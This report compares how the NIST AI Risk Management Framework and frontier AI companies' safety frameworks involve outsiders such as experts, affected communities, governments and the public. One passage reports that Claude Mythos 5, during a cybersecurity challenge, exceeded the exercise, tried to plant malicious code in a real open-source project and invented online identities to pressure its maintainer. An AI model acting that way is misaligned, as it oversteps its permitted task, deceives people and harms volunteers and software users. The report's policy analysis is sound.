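# Stakeholder engagement in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and in frontier AI safety frameworks

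## The two kinds of document and the question between them

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Later that year, the companies that build the most capable AI models began to publish frontier AI safety frameworks, in which each company explains how it will keep its own models from contributing to a catastrophe. The two kinds of document differ over who takes part in managing risk. NIST asks organisations to gather feedback from people outside the development team, including communities that never use the system, and to apply that feedback in design. The companies rely mainly on their own staff and on experts they invite.

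### The AI RMF

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST wrote it largely in public. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and met many small groups. On the engagement page for its *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST says it also approached companies, government agencies, universities and non-profits that represent consumers and civil society. NIST also says there that it considered every suggestion.

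The NIST framework is voluntary and applies to any AI system in any sector. An organisation may adopt only some parts of it, and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the listed actions "do not constitute a checklist". The Core has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 numbered outcomes called subcategories. Under Govern, an organisation sets up the policies, responsibilities and habits that the other three functions depend on. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could help or harm, in enough detail to make an initial decision on whether to build it. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the system for the risks it has mapped. Under Manage, it ranks those risks, decides how to treat each one and responds when something goes wrong. All four functions include requests for outside feedback.

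NIST has since added companion documents, including a 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure. It is also revising version 1.0, according to the framework's main page. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction does not mention engagement with outsiders, but it does affect nearby text, since one Govern category concerns workforce diversity. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST accordingly retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

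### Frontier frameworks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea of a frontier framework, and a company first piloted one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

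Most frontier safety frameworks follow the same reasoning. The company begins with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to mass harm. The most common threats are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. For each path, the company sets a capability threshold, the level at which the danger becomes serious. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company then tests its models, trying to draw out their full ability so that it does not mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must protect the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a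 stolen copy) and restrict what users can do with it. If those safeguards fall short, the company holds back the release or stops development.

Not every company commits to the whole sequence. METR found safeguards on deployment in all twelve frameworks and capability thresholds in nine. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR sorted the contents into nine common elements, none of which is feedback from users, affected communities or the public. The closest is accountability, which covers oversight by boards and third parties. This suggests that the frameworks don't call for such feedback, but METR was cataloguing what they share and could have left out a clause that appears in only one or two.

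By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions of their safety frameworks, according to *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of company grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute still found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Unclear decision authority directly affects participation, because outsiders cannot tell whom they would have to persuade. In September 2026 technology executives signed a similar, non-binding White House accord. The signatories promised internal controls, stress tests and independent third-party evaluators, according to Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026).

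### Who the outsiders are

"Stakeholder" is the widest term in this field, covering anyone involved in an AI system or with an interest in what it does. An early NIST concept paper called for all stakeholders to take part in risk management and listed them, from an organisation's leadership, engineers and testers to end users and affected communities. Version 1.0 of the framework uses "AI actor" as its working term. NIST took the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which defines AI actors as those who play an active role in a system's lifecycle, but NIST also applies the term to groups that may play no active role.

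Three groups outside a company matter most for what follows, and NIST's *Appendix A* describes versions of each. Domain experts contribute knowledge of a field or industry, and they are external experts when they come from outside the company, usually by invitation. An affected community is any group that an AI system, or a decision based on its output, affects directly or indirectly, whether or not its members use the system. The general public is everyone, and NIST describes a modest role for it, saying that it may motivate what other AI actors do.

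Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic introduced in 2026, shows how much the positions of these groups can differ. The first example is a virologist. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, it used expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model, and a trial of how much the model improved people's work on virology protocols. A virologist in such an exercise has knowledge that the company's engineers lack, and her findings can inform decisions about safeguards. Those decisions matter because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Very few people have this role. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of the chemical and biological testing of a later version, says that the evaluations that depended on human judgement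 may have involved fewer than ten experts, three of them on chemical weapons. It also objects that Anthropic did not ask a third party to make its own preliminary assessment. Advising on a company's test is a different job from independently checking the company's conclusion, although people describe both as external expert review.

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, inventing online identities to press for the code's approval. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that a human maintainer spotted the code and refused it. This volunteer had not agreed to test anything and need never have used the model, but still belongs to an affected community in NIST's sense. The maintainer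 also knows things that a virologist does not, such as how a small project reviews contributions and what it is like to be pressured by a crowd of strangers.

A final example is a retired bus driver who has never used a chatbot. She cannot improve a virology test and has no incident to report, but she would be exposed like everybody else if someone used an AI model to start a pandemic. She could contribute a judgement about how much of that risk is worth taking, and for what benefit.

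Her case shows why NIST's vocabulary is hard to apply to catastrophic risk. If a system screens job applicants, an organisation can work out roughly whom it affects and talk to them. A pandemic could affect anyone, so the affected community and the general public are the same people. A company cannot consult all of them. It would need either a way to choose a few people to speak for the rest, such as a random sample, or a body with a claim to represent them, such as a legislature.

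### How much say they have

Stakeholder engagement varies in how much influence participants have, as well as in who takes part. Sherry Arnstein's classic 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which drew on American urban programmes of the 1960s, arranges participation on eight rungs according to how much power citizens hold. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials manage people under the name of participation. Arnstein grouped the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because citizens can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Citizens hold real power over the result only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

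The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) later produced a widely used spectrum with five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Arnstein argued that higher rungs on her ladder are better, while IAP2 holds that the right level depends on the decision. This makes the IAP2 spectrum safer to use where the merits of public participation are in dispute. Four levels are enough for AI, with collaborate and empower merged into one.

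| Level | What the organisation does | What outsiders can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Publishes its framework, test results or incident reports | Nothing directly, though they can criticise |
| Consulting | Asks for views, then decides alone | The decision, if the organisation chooses to listen |
| Involving | Works with outsiders while the options are still open, and tells them what it did with their input | The options and the reasons for choosing among them |
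| Sharing the decision | Gives outsiders a vote, a veto or a binding recommendation | The outcome |

Later sections place each practice on this scale. A practice's level is separate from who takes part in it. For example, a company might involve a dozen biologists deeply in its testing but only inform the public, and describing both only as "external engagement" would hide the difference.

The AI RMF sits lower on the scale than its reputation might suggest. NIST's *Audience* (2023) distinguishes a primary audience, the people who design, build, deploy, evaluate and use AI systems, from a separate audience that "informs the primary audience". Affected communities are in the separate audience, along with advocacy groups, researchers and trade associations. NIST writes that these groups can set boundaries for how AI operates, but none of the 72 subcategories gives outsiders a vote on a release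 or a veto over it, so an organisation could follow the whole framework and still make every decision itself.

### Two questions, and what a text can prove

Do frontier frameworks really leave out engagement with outsiders, or do they include it in a form that a reader of the AI RMF would not recognise? And should they include it? Answering one question does not settle the other. Even if the frameworks involve outsiders far less than the AI RMF does, that could be defensible if ordinary people have nothing useful to add to a threshold for weapons-related abilities. A framework that comes close to the AI RMF on paper could still be objectionable if the only outsiders with any influence are those the company has picked.

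The documents alone are not enough to answer even the factual question. A company that does not mention the public in its frontier framework has made no promise there, but it may still consult people under another policy or without a written one. It may also apply the AI RMF to its everyday products and keep the frontier framework for catastrophic risks. Conversely, an organisation can endorse the AI RMF but skip the subcategories on feedback, since NIST lets users choose which ones to apply. Companies also break promises. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited a study of earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies, which found the best record on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and the worst on securing model weights. Weight security appears in eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, so companies do not necessarily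 keep the commitments they make most often.

A fair comparison therefore sets text against text and practice against practice, and allows for the difference in genre. NIST wrote general guidance for other organisations to adapt, and its subcategories describe desirable outcomes. A frontier framework is one company's statement about its own conduct, and each sentence the company adds exposes it to risk. In California that risk is now legal, because Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that never promised to consult the public can stop doing so whenever it likes, so writing consultation into the framework gives outsiders a commitment they can hold it to.

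## What the AI RMF asks organisations to do with outside feedback

Fifteen of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories concern people outside the team that builds or runs an AI system. Govern 5.1 and Govern 5.2 set out the general approach to outside feedback, and the other thirteen apply it at particular stages, from first listing a system's requirements to notifying people after an accident.

Under Govern 5.1, NIST expects an organisation to have policies and practices to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate" feedback about how an AI system could affect individuals and society. This feedback should come from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system. Under Govern 5.2, that team should have a mechanism for regularly incorporating "adjudicated feedback from relevant AI actors" into design and implementation. A company that collects complaints but has no way of getting them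 to its engineers would fall short on both.

Read literally, "external to the team" in Govern 5.1 includes a company's own lawyers if they work outside the engineering team, so a company could satisfy the provision by consulting its own staff. Similarly, Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers "and/or independent assessors", so a company could meet that part of it by using only the internal experts.

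### The provisions, stage by stage

The table lists all fifteen subcategories, along with Manage 2, a category whose heading mentions outside input although its subcategories do not.

| Provision | Whom the organisation hears | When | What it does with the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 5.1 | People outside the team | Throughout | Collects, considers, prioritises and integrates it |
| Govern 5.2 | Relevant AI actors | Regularly | Builds adjudicated feedback into design |
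| Map 1.2 | A demographically diverse group with expertise in several fields and in user experience | While establishing the context | Documents their participation |
| Map 1.6 | Relevant AI actors | While setting requirements | Draws the system's requirements from them |
| Map 5.1 | People outside the team, as one possible source | While estimating impacts | Documents how likely and how large each impact is |
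| Map 5.2 | Relevant AI actors | Regularly | Assigns staff to engagement and integrates feedback on good, bad and unexpected impacts |
| Measure 1.2 | Affected communities, indirectly, through reports of errors and impacts | At regular reviews | Updates its metrics and controls |
| Measure 1.3 | Domain experts, users, outside AI actors and affected communities | During assessments | Consults them as its risk tolerance requires |
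| Measure 3.3 | End users and affected communities | While the system is in use | Lets them report problems and appeal outcomes, and connects this to its metrics |
| Measure 4.1 | Domain experts and end users | When choosing how to measure risk | Documents the approach |
| Measure 4.2 | Domain experts and relevant AI actors | When interpreting results | Checks that the system works consistently as intended |
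| Measure 4.3 | Relevant AI actors, including affected communities | Over time | Documents improvements and declines |
| Manage 2 | Relevant AI actors | When planning how to treat risks | Takes their input into account |
| Manage 4.1 | Users and other relevant AI actors | After deployment | Evaluates their input and provides for appeal, override and decommissioning |
| Manage 4.2 | Interested parties | When updating the system | Engages them regularly as part of continual improvement |
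| Manage 4.3 | Relevant AI actors, including affected communities | After an incident or error | Tells them about it |

Map 1.6 gives outsiders their best chance to change what a company builds, because requirements come before a design. People the company consults during the Map function could even persuade it to drop the project, since it first decides whether to proceed at the end of that function. Once Measure 4.3 applies, the system is running, and outsiders' comments can mainly show whether it is getting better or worse.

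Measure 3.3 comes closest to giving individuals a right. Under it, a job applicant rejected by a screening system could report a problem and appeal the outcome, even though she never chose to use the system. The organisation should also connect these reports to the metrics it uses to judge the system. The IT consultancy Avanade gave an example in its published comments on NIST's March 2022 draft. A company could count how many customers a day ask to switch from its chatbot to a human, and open a review once the count reached 20.

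This suits frequent, small harms. It's much less useful for a pandemic, where the first confirmed case could already be part of a disaster. Under Measure 3.2, organisations consider ways to track risks that are hard to assess with current techniques. It's probably the Measure subcategory that fits catastrophic risk best, but it doesn't mention outside feedback.

The reasons NIST gives for engagement help explain this pattern. The text on Map lists eight benefits of gathering broad perspectives, such as checking assumptions about where people will use a system and anticipating uses the designers did not intend. All eight concern what the organisation can learn, and none concerns consent or a right to a say in a risk that someone else is creating. On this reasoning, a company should consult people who know something it doesn't, but has little reason to consult the retired bus driver from the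 previous section, who can offer only a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

On the four-level scale of influence, most of these provisions are at the consulting level. Map 1.6 and Map 5.2 could reach the involving level, because outsiders can contribute while options are still open. But that level also requires telling people what happened to their input, and none of the fifteen subcategories includes that step. Manage 4.3 comes closest, but it covers communication about incidents and errors.

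### What the Playbook adds

Most subcategories are only a sentence or two long, so organisations have to turn to the AI RMF Playbook, an online companion that is also voluntary, for suggested ways to carry them out. According to its chapter on the first function, *Govern*, engagement begins when an organisation commissions a system and continues to the end of the system's life. It can help the organisation decide whether to pursue a project at all. The guidance recommends that the people running this work have expertise in participatory practices and qualitative methods and be able to translate what they hear for a technical audience. For example, if a patient says that a system "treats me like a number", an engineer cannot act on the remark until somebody finds out which screen or question caused it.

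NIST suggests several feedback channels for Govern 5.1, and they reach different people. A bug bounty pays outsiders who find flaws, so it attracts people with technical skill, whether or not the system affects them. Recourse for faulty outputs serves people the system has already harmed. User research reaches customers. Only participatory engagement with individuals and communities who may experience negative impacts is aimed at people who neither use the system nor know how to test it. The references include Microsoft's guide to the "community jury", in which people affected by a product hear from its makers and deliberate about it.

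Under the guidance, organisations should also verify that they have considered feedback from all intended users, including those who might be overlooked, such as older people, people with disabilities and those with little access to the internet. Under Govern 1.5, NIST adds ways for affected people to contest outcomes and to opt out. People can opt out of using a bank's chatbot, for example, but that option cannot protect them from the consequences of a stolen model.

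NIST describes consultation with subject matter experts as complementing the findings of participatory work and helping to identify harms that internal staff had not considered. The frontier companies, by contrast, treat invited experts as their main source of outside feedback.

In the same passage, NIST warns that organisations often treat engagement as merely consultative, which can lead to unintended "participation washing", where consultation makes an organisation look open but changes nothing. NIST suggests being transparent about the purpose of the exercise. That would stop a company from misleading participants, but it would not give them any influence. A company could announce in advance that a consultation will not affect a release, which Arnstein would still have called tokenism.

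### Who decides which feedback counts

Govern 5.2 refers to "adjudicated feedback", which the Core does not define, but the meaning is fairly clear from how NIST uses "adjudication" elsewhere. In the August 2022 draft, NIST invited the public to submit additions to the Playbook "for adjudication on a rolling basis", with a review twice a year. Govern 1.5 of the Playbook describes "appeal and override" procedures that allow human adjudication of a system's output. In both cases someone examines a submission and decides on its merits, so feedback is adjudicated once someone with authority has accepted it, rejected it or accepted part of it.

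Organisations need some way to adjudicate outside feedback, because outsiders disagree with one another, some are mistaken, and a few may be trying to make a system less safe. But Govern 5.2 leaves the organisation to judge complaints about its own product. It allows an independent adjudicator or a published list of decisions with reasons, but requires neither.

The Playbook offers little help on this point. NIST suggests five main actions under Govern 5.2, and only one concerns feedback. It is to give all relevant AI actors "meaningful opportunities" to comment on design and implementation. The rest of the guidance is mostly about risk tolerance, which an organisation's leadership establishes. The organisation should assign each system to a tolerance level by combining the size of a possible impact with its likelihood. NIST lists laws, regulation, best practices and industry standards as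 things that should inform the tolerances, but doesn't list the views of affected communities.

So in practice, a subcategory about feedback leads to a limit that management sets. This makes some sense, because an organisation can't rank complaints without knowing how much harm it will accept. It also means that outsiders mostly supply evidence about how large a risk is, and management decides whether it is too large.

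### A hospital's report, from intake to reply

An invented case shows how the provisions fit together. A hospital network uses a planning assistant that a software vendor built on an AI company's general-purpose model. While preparing for an outbreak, the network's infection-control staff ask the assistant how long to isolate people exposed to a dangerous pathogen. It gives a period several days too short, without indicating any uncertainty. A nurse notices the error because she remembers the official guidance.

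The nurse first needs a way to report the problem. Measure 3.3 covers a channel for reporting problems, and Manage 4.1 covers capturing and evaluating what users report after deployment. But her hospital's contract is with the vendor, and the fault may be in the AI company's model. NIST's Playbook suggests that organisations document whether third parties such as end users, vendors and workers have a process for reporting risks. If the AI company has one, the vendor can pass on the nurse's questions, the answers she received and the version of the model.

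The AI company treats the report first as a possible incident and then as feedback. Other hospitals may be relying on the same answer, so the company warns them under Manage 4.3 and tells them to follow official guidance in the meantime. Under Manage 2.4, it also has a way to switch off the affected function if the error proves widespread.

Next the company estimates how bad the problem is, as Map 5.1 describes. The NIST Playbook gives a common formula, in which risk is roughly impact multiplied by likelihood. Suppose the company scores each from one to five. Its engineers score likelihood at three, but impact at only two because they assume a doctor checks every answer. The company classes the resulting score of six as low. The hospital then explains that during a night shift a bed manager may act on the answer alone. The company raises the impact score to five, which brings the total to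 fifteen, and reclasses the risk as high. Its engineers could hardly have learned from their own tests how the hospital uses the model.

To find the cause, the company consults epidemiologists and the hospital's staff under Measure 1.3, and builds a new test from planners' real questions under Measure 4.1. The results point to one of the company's own safeguards, a filter meant to keep the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The filter has been removing details of how certain pathogens spread, and the model has been filling the gap with a typical figure for milder diseases. Measure 1.2 also applies, because the existing metrics counted each blocked detail as a success and need to change.

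The company then adjudicates the hospital's two requests, which are to correct the answers and to remove the filter for everyone in health care. It accepts that the answers are wrong and dangerous, but declines to remove the filter for a whole sector because it can't tell a hospital planner from somebody pretending to be one. As a compromise, it changes the design so that users are told when an answer leaves something out and are referred to public-health guidance. It also begins work on fuller access for hospitals whose identity it can verify. Under Govern 5.2, the engineers receive these decisions as requirements for the next update. The hospital's staff try the new version, and the company records the fall in errors under Measure 4.3.

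Finally, the company writes to the nurse to tell her what was wrong, what it has changed, which request it refused and why. A company that follows the AI RMF closely would tell the hospital about the error, because Manage 4.3 covers that. No subcategory mentions explaining the refusal, so the company does that as a courtesy. Although the nurse's report led to a safer product, neither she nor the patients who depended on her to notice the error had any part in deciding how to balance protection against biological weapons with inconvenience to hospitals.

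### How strong the duty is

The AI RMF creates no legal duty to consult anyone, and a company that leaves out Govern 5 can still say accurately that it uses the framework. Outsiders would struggle to check even a claim to follow more of the framework, because many of the engagement subcategories call for documentation but none requires the organisation to publish it. The March 2022 draft stated that nobody should use the framework to certify an AI system, and NIST wrote in the August draft that the framework is "not a compliance mechanism".

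The wording of Measure 1.3 weakens it further. Organisations consult domain experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", and under Map 1.5 each organisation determines its own tolerance. A company willing to take large risks with other people's safety can therefore conclude that consultation is unnecessary, even though those people might want to object to that willingness.

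NIST writes that engagement may vary with a system's risk level, and the Playbook recommends more resources and oversight for riskier systems. This flexibility is reasonable, since a small firm that uses AI to sort its own invoices has no reason to convene a panel of citizens. By the same reasoning, the developer of a model that could help people make weapons should consult more widely than almost anybody else. The risk-tolerance clause gives a frontier company discretion, but using it to justify consulting only invited experts would go against the rest of the framework, which gives the company a reason to engage more.

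### From "stakeholders" to "AI actors"

Earlier drafts gave the public a more prominent place. NIST's March 2022 draft named four stakeholder groups as intended audiences: those who build and deploy systems, those who operate and evaluate them, external stakeholders such as advocacy groups and standards bodies, and the general public. Ideally, members of all four groups would take part in risk management or be represented in it. The draft also listed communities among the bodies that could set risk thresholds, alongside companies, industries and regulators.

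In the August draft, the main term for the framework's users was "AI actors", but NIST still used "stakeholder" in places. It asked readers to contribute guidance on the draft's "stakeholder engagement elements", including ways to involve outside communities in assessing risk. According to Deltek's *NIST Issues Second Draft of the AI Risk Management Framework*, a summary for government contractors, the heading of Govern 5 still referred to "robust stakeholder engagement". In version 1.0 the heading became "robust engagement with relevant AI actors".

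The change looks more like an effort to use one term consistently than a decision to exclude anybody. The OECD's definition alone would leave out people who are only affected by a system, because they play no active role in it. But Appendix A of version 1.0 describes affected communities and the general public as well as developers, and Measure 4.3 and Manage 4.3 refer to "relevant AI actors, including affected communities". The Playbook's guidance on Govern 5.1 also still refers to stakeholders throughout.

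NIST also uses the new term, "AI actors", inconsistently. Measure 1.3 lists affected communities separately from AI actors, so a company that wants a narrow reading can find support for one. The word "relevant" adds more discretion, since the organisation decides who qualifies. No subcategory names the general public. In the March draft, NIST hoped the public would be present or represented, but in the Core it writes only that risk management should reflect diverse perspectives, "potentially including the views of AI actors outside the organization".

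### Developers of general-purpose models

NIST wrote the engagement provisions for systems with a particular use. Under Map 1.1, an organisation documents the settings in which it will deploy a system and the types of people who will use it. Under Measure 4.1, it ties its measurements to those settings. A bank can do this for a lending model. The developer of a general-purpose model sells access to thousands of businesses and often learns only afterwards how they use it, so it can't easily identify which communities to talk to.

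Profiles adapt the AI RMF's general guidance to a particular kind of system. NIST's own profile for generative AI proposes actions for the risks specific to that technology. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have produced another, which adapts the subcategories for developers of general-purpose models. Some of them had already addressed catastrophic risk in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), by Anthony Barrett and colleagues. NIST lists that paper in the Playbook as a reference on impact assessment, so people working on the AI RMF have had catastrophic risk in mind from early on. Following a profile is voluntary, as is following the framework itself.

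### The revision

All of this wording may change in the revision of version 1.0, after which NIST plans to update the Playbook. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a revised draft.

If NIST removes only the references that the AI Action Plan listed, most of the engagement provisions should remain. Govern 5, Map 5.2, Measure 3.3 and the three relevant parts of Manage 4 do not mention misinformation, diversity or climate change. The provisions about who takes part are most at risk. Under Map 1.2, participants should reflect "demographic diversity", and under Govern 3.1, a diverse team should inform decisions. Without those words, an organisation would still gather people from several disciplines, but it would have less reason to ask whether they resemble the people its system affects.

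The Playbook could lose more, because its advice to seek out historically excluded groups might count as a reference to inclusion, and its mention of environmental concerns in stakeholder feedback is close to what the instruction on climate covers. The Playbook contains most of the practical detail. If NIST removed its explanation of whom to look for and how to reach them, organisations would have much less guidance, even if Govern 5.1 itself stayed the same.

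NIST may also write "super intelligence" in the revised text, under the September 2026 order on federal terminology. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the new term covers the same systems as the old one, and the definition in federal law is unchanged. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) already uses the new term in a set of voluntary practices that include coordinating with affected parties after an incident.

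## What frontier frameworks say about people outside the company

The frontier frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe people outside the company testing models, giving opinions or receiving information. Nearly all of these people are experts, evaluators or government officials. The frameworks occasionally mention users as a source of evidence, and they mention the public as readers. None of them mentions affected communities.

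In early December 2026, the versions in force are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 on 17 April, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a replacement for OpenAI's framework was under way. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

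### What the companies promised in Seoul

In the commitments they signed in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. They agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing a model's risks, judging whether the framework is adequate and checking that the company follows it.

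The words "if at all" let a company keep the last promise without involving the public, provided it says so. None of the three companies states in its framework that it doesn't involve the public. Each describes the outsiders it may involve, and readers have to infer that the public isn't among them.

### Who comes in, and on what terms

The table lists the main passages in the three frameworks that give an outsider some part.

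| Company | Outsider | When | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | External evaluators | While testing a model | "As appropriate" |
| Anthropic | Trusted external parties with relevant expertise | While preparing a Risk Report | "Will usually" seek feedback |
| Anthropic | External reviewers | Within a week of the report going to the board | Will in two situations, otherwise works towards it |
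| Anthropic | Third-party compliance reviewer | About once a year | Will |
| Anthropic | Policymakers | Once models could help create novel biological or chemical weapons | Will share recommendations |
| Anthropic | The public | Every three to six months | Will publish the Risk Report, with redactions |
| OpenAI | Academics, independent experts, industry bodies, the US government and its partners | While choosing which dangers to track | "Where appropriate" |
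| OpenAI | External experts | While studying dangers it does not yet formally track | Will collaborate |
| OpenAI | US national security bodies | While working out how to assess nuclear risk | Will engage |
| OpenAI | Third-party evaluators | While testing a model's abilities | Will, if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and testing is "available and feasible" |
| OpenAI | Third-party testers | While testing safeguards | Will, if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and good testers are available |
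| OpenAI | Independent experts | While its safety committee weighs a release | "May opt" to ask |
| OpenAI | Users | While checking that safeguards work | Their reports are possible evidence |
| OpenAI | The public | At major releases | Will publish results and reasoning, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind | External experts | When a model approaches a capability threshold | "As needed" |
| Google DeepMind | External actors, including governments | Not specified | "May engage", where appropriate |
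| Google DeepMind | Government authorities | When a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | "Aim to share" information |
| Google DeepMind | Other external organisations | Not specified | "May also consider" disclosing information |

Anthropic and OpenAI make some of their firmest promises to people who will only read the results. Commitments that would let an outsider influence a decision tend to be qualified with "usually", "may" or "where appropriate". Google DeepMind's framework contains no unconditional promise to any outsider and no commitment to publish test results, though the company may publish them in practice.

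No company's framework requires it to tell outsiders which of their comments it accepted or why it rejected the rest. Anthropic comes closest, since it expects to spend some time answering reviewers' follow-up questions. The NIST AI RMF has the same gap. On the four-level scale of influence, publishing results counts as informing, and almost everything else in the table counts as consulting. OpenAI's collaboration with experts on dangers it is still studying could count as involving, since the options are still open, but only for those experts, and no company shares decisions with anyone outside it.

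### Outside experts

The frontier frameworks have clear counterparts to the AI RMF's provisions on domain experts and independent assessors, and Anthropic's framework is in some ways stricter than NIST's.

Anthropic's main document is the Risk Report, which covers the dangers of its released models and some internal ones. Company specialists draft it and ask colleagues to find weaknesses, and the company will usually ask trusted outside experts to do the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. The list of papers they send doesn't include outside feedback. That may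 be loose drafting, but if the list is taken literally, the board and the trust might never see an outside expert's objection.

The policy also provides for a fuller external review. Reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed and publish their view of its evidence, reasoning and redactions. They need to understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can't have a relative, partner or housemate who works there. The trust must approve them. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the company, including its conduct during the review. NIST does not ask for anything this specific.

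Anthropic must commission this review in only two situations. The first is when the trust requests it, under a power Anthropic added in April 2026. The second is when a model could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public report is missing so much that readers could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Otherwise, the company is "working toward" external review, which it describes as an experiment.

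The review also comes late, since most reports will cover models that customers are already using. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days of sending out the report. It must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but that analysis doesn't require external review. Reviewers can therefore influence the next release more easily than the one they are reviewing. A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but doesn't assess whether the company's decisions were sound.

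OpenAI leaves more to its own judgement. It first runs automated tests and compares the scores with preset levels. If a model stays below those levels, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, may recommend no further action. If OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties when feasible. But outside evaluators are most valuable when the automated tests have missed something, and in that case OpenAI would have little reason to bring them in.

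The committee may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, which becomes part of its analysis. The committee can only recommend. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes the final decision and may act without the committee. The board can reverse that decision. An expert who objects therefore has to persuade the committee and then the person who appointed it.

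Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed" but does not explain who decides when they are needed. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, called the new version an improvement but found that it still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Meta's February 2025 framework, which the company has since expanded, similarly provided for involving external experts where Meta thought that appropriate.

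Company practice is changing faster than the frameworks. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, chief executives of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting independent evaluators with employee-like access. This would give the evaluators far more information than outside reviewers normally have, but it wouldn't widen the range of people involved, because the companies would still be choosing technical specialists.

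### Governments

None of the AI RMF's fifteen engagement subcategories lists governments as a group to consult, so the companies' frameworks go beyond the AI RMF where they involve governments.

Google DeepMind aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The information could include test results and the company's plans for reducing the danger. "Aim" is a weak verb to use when the company's own staff have already concluded that the public is at risk.

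OpenAI takes feedback from the US government and its partners when it chooses which dangers to track. It also promises to engage with "US national security stakeholders" on nuclear risks, because outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the word "stakeholders" only once more, for people inside the company who receive security findings. NIST's March 2022 draft used the same word for groups that included the general public.

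In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic standard. The current version, 3.4, has no equivalent commitment, although Anthropic now deals with some legal requirements in separate documents. Anthropic instead commits to sharing recommendations with policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying biological and chemical threats.

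Governments also matter here because an elected government can claim to represent the public. OpenAI relies on that idea in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, when it asks governments to set common rules on transparency and to strengthen public institutions that evaluate models before release. This is a serious answer to the problem of consulting everyone, because a legislature, unlike a panel of virologists, can claim to speak for people like a retired bus driver.

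The frameworks don't use governments in that way. In them, officials are security specialists, recipients of warnings or one source of advice among several, and no company asks them how much risk the public should bear. OpenAI names only the United States and its partners, though an engineered pandemic would reach people whose governments had no contact with the company. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced an earlier version of its framework, it promised to work with "partners across society" and gave one example, sharing information with government authorities.

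### Users and people who never chose the product

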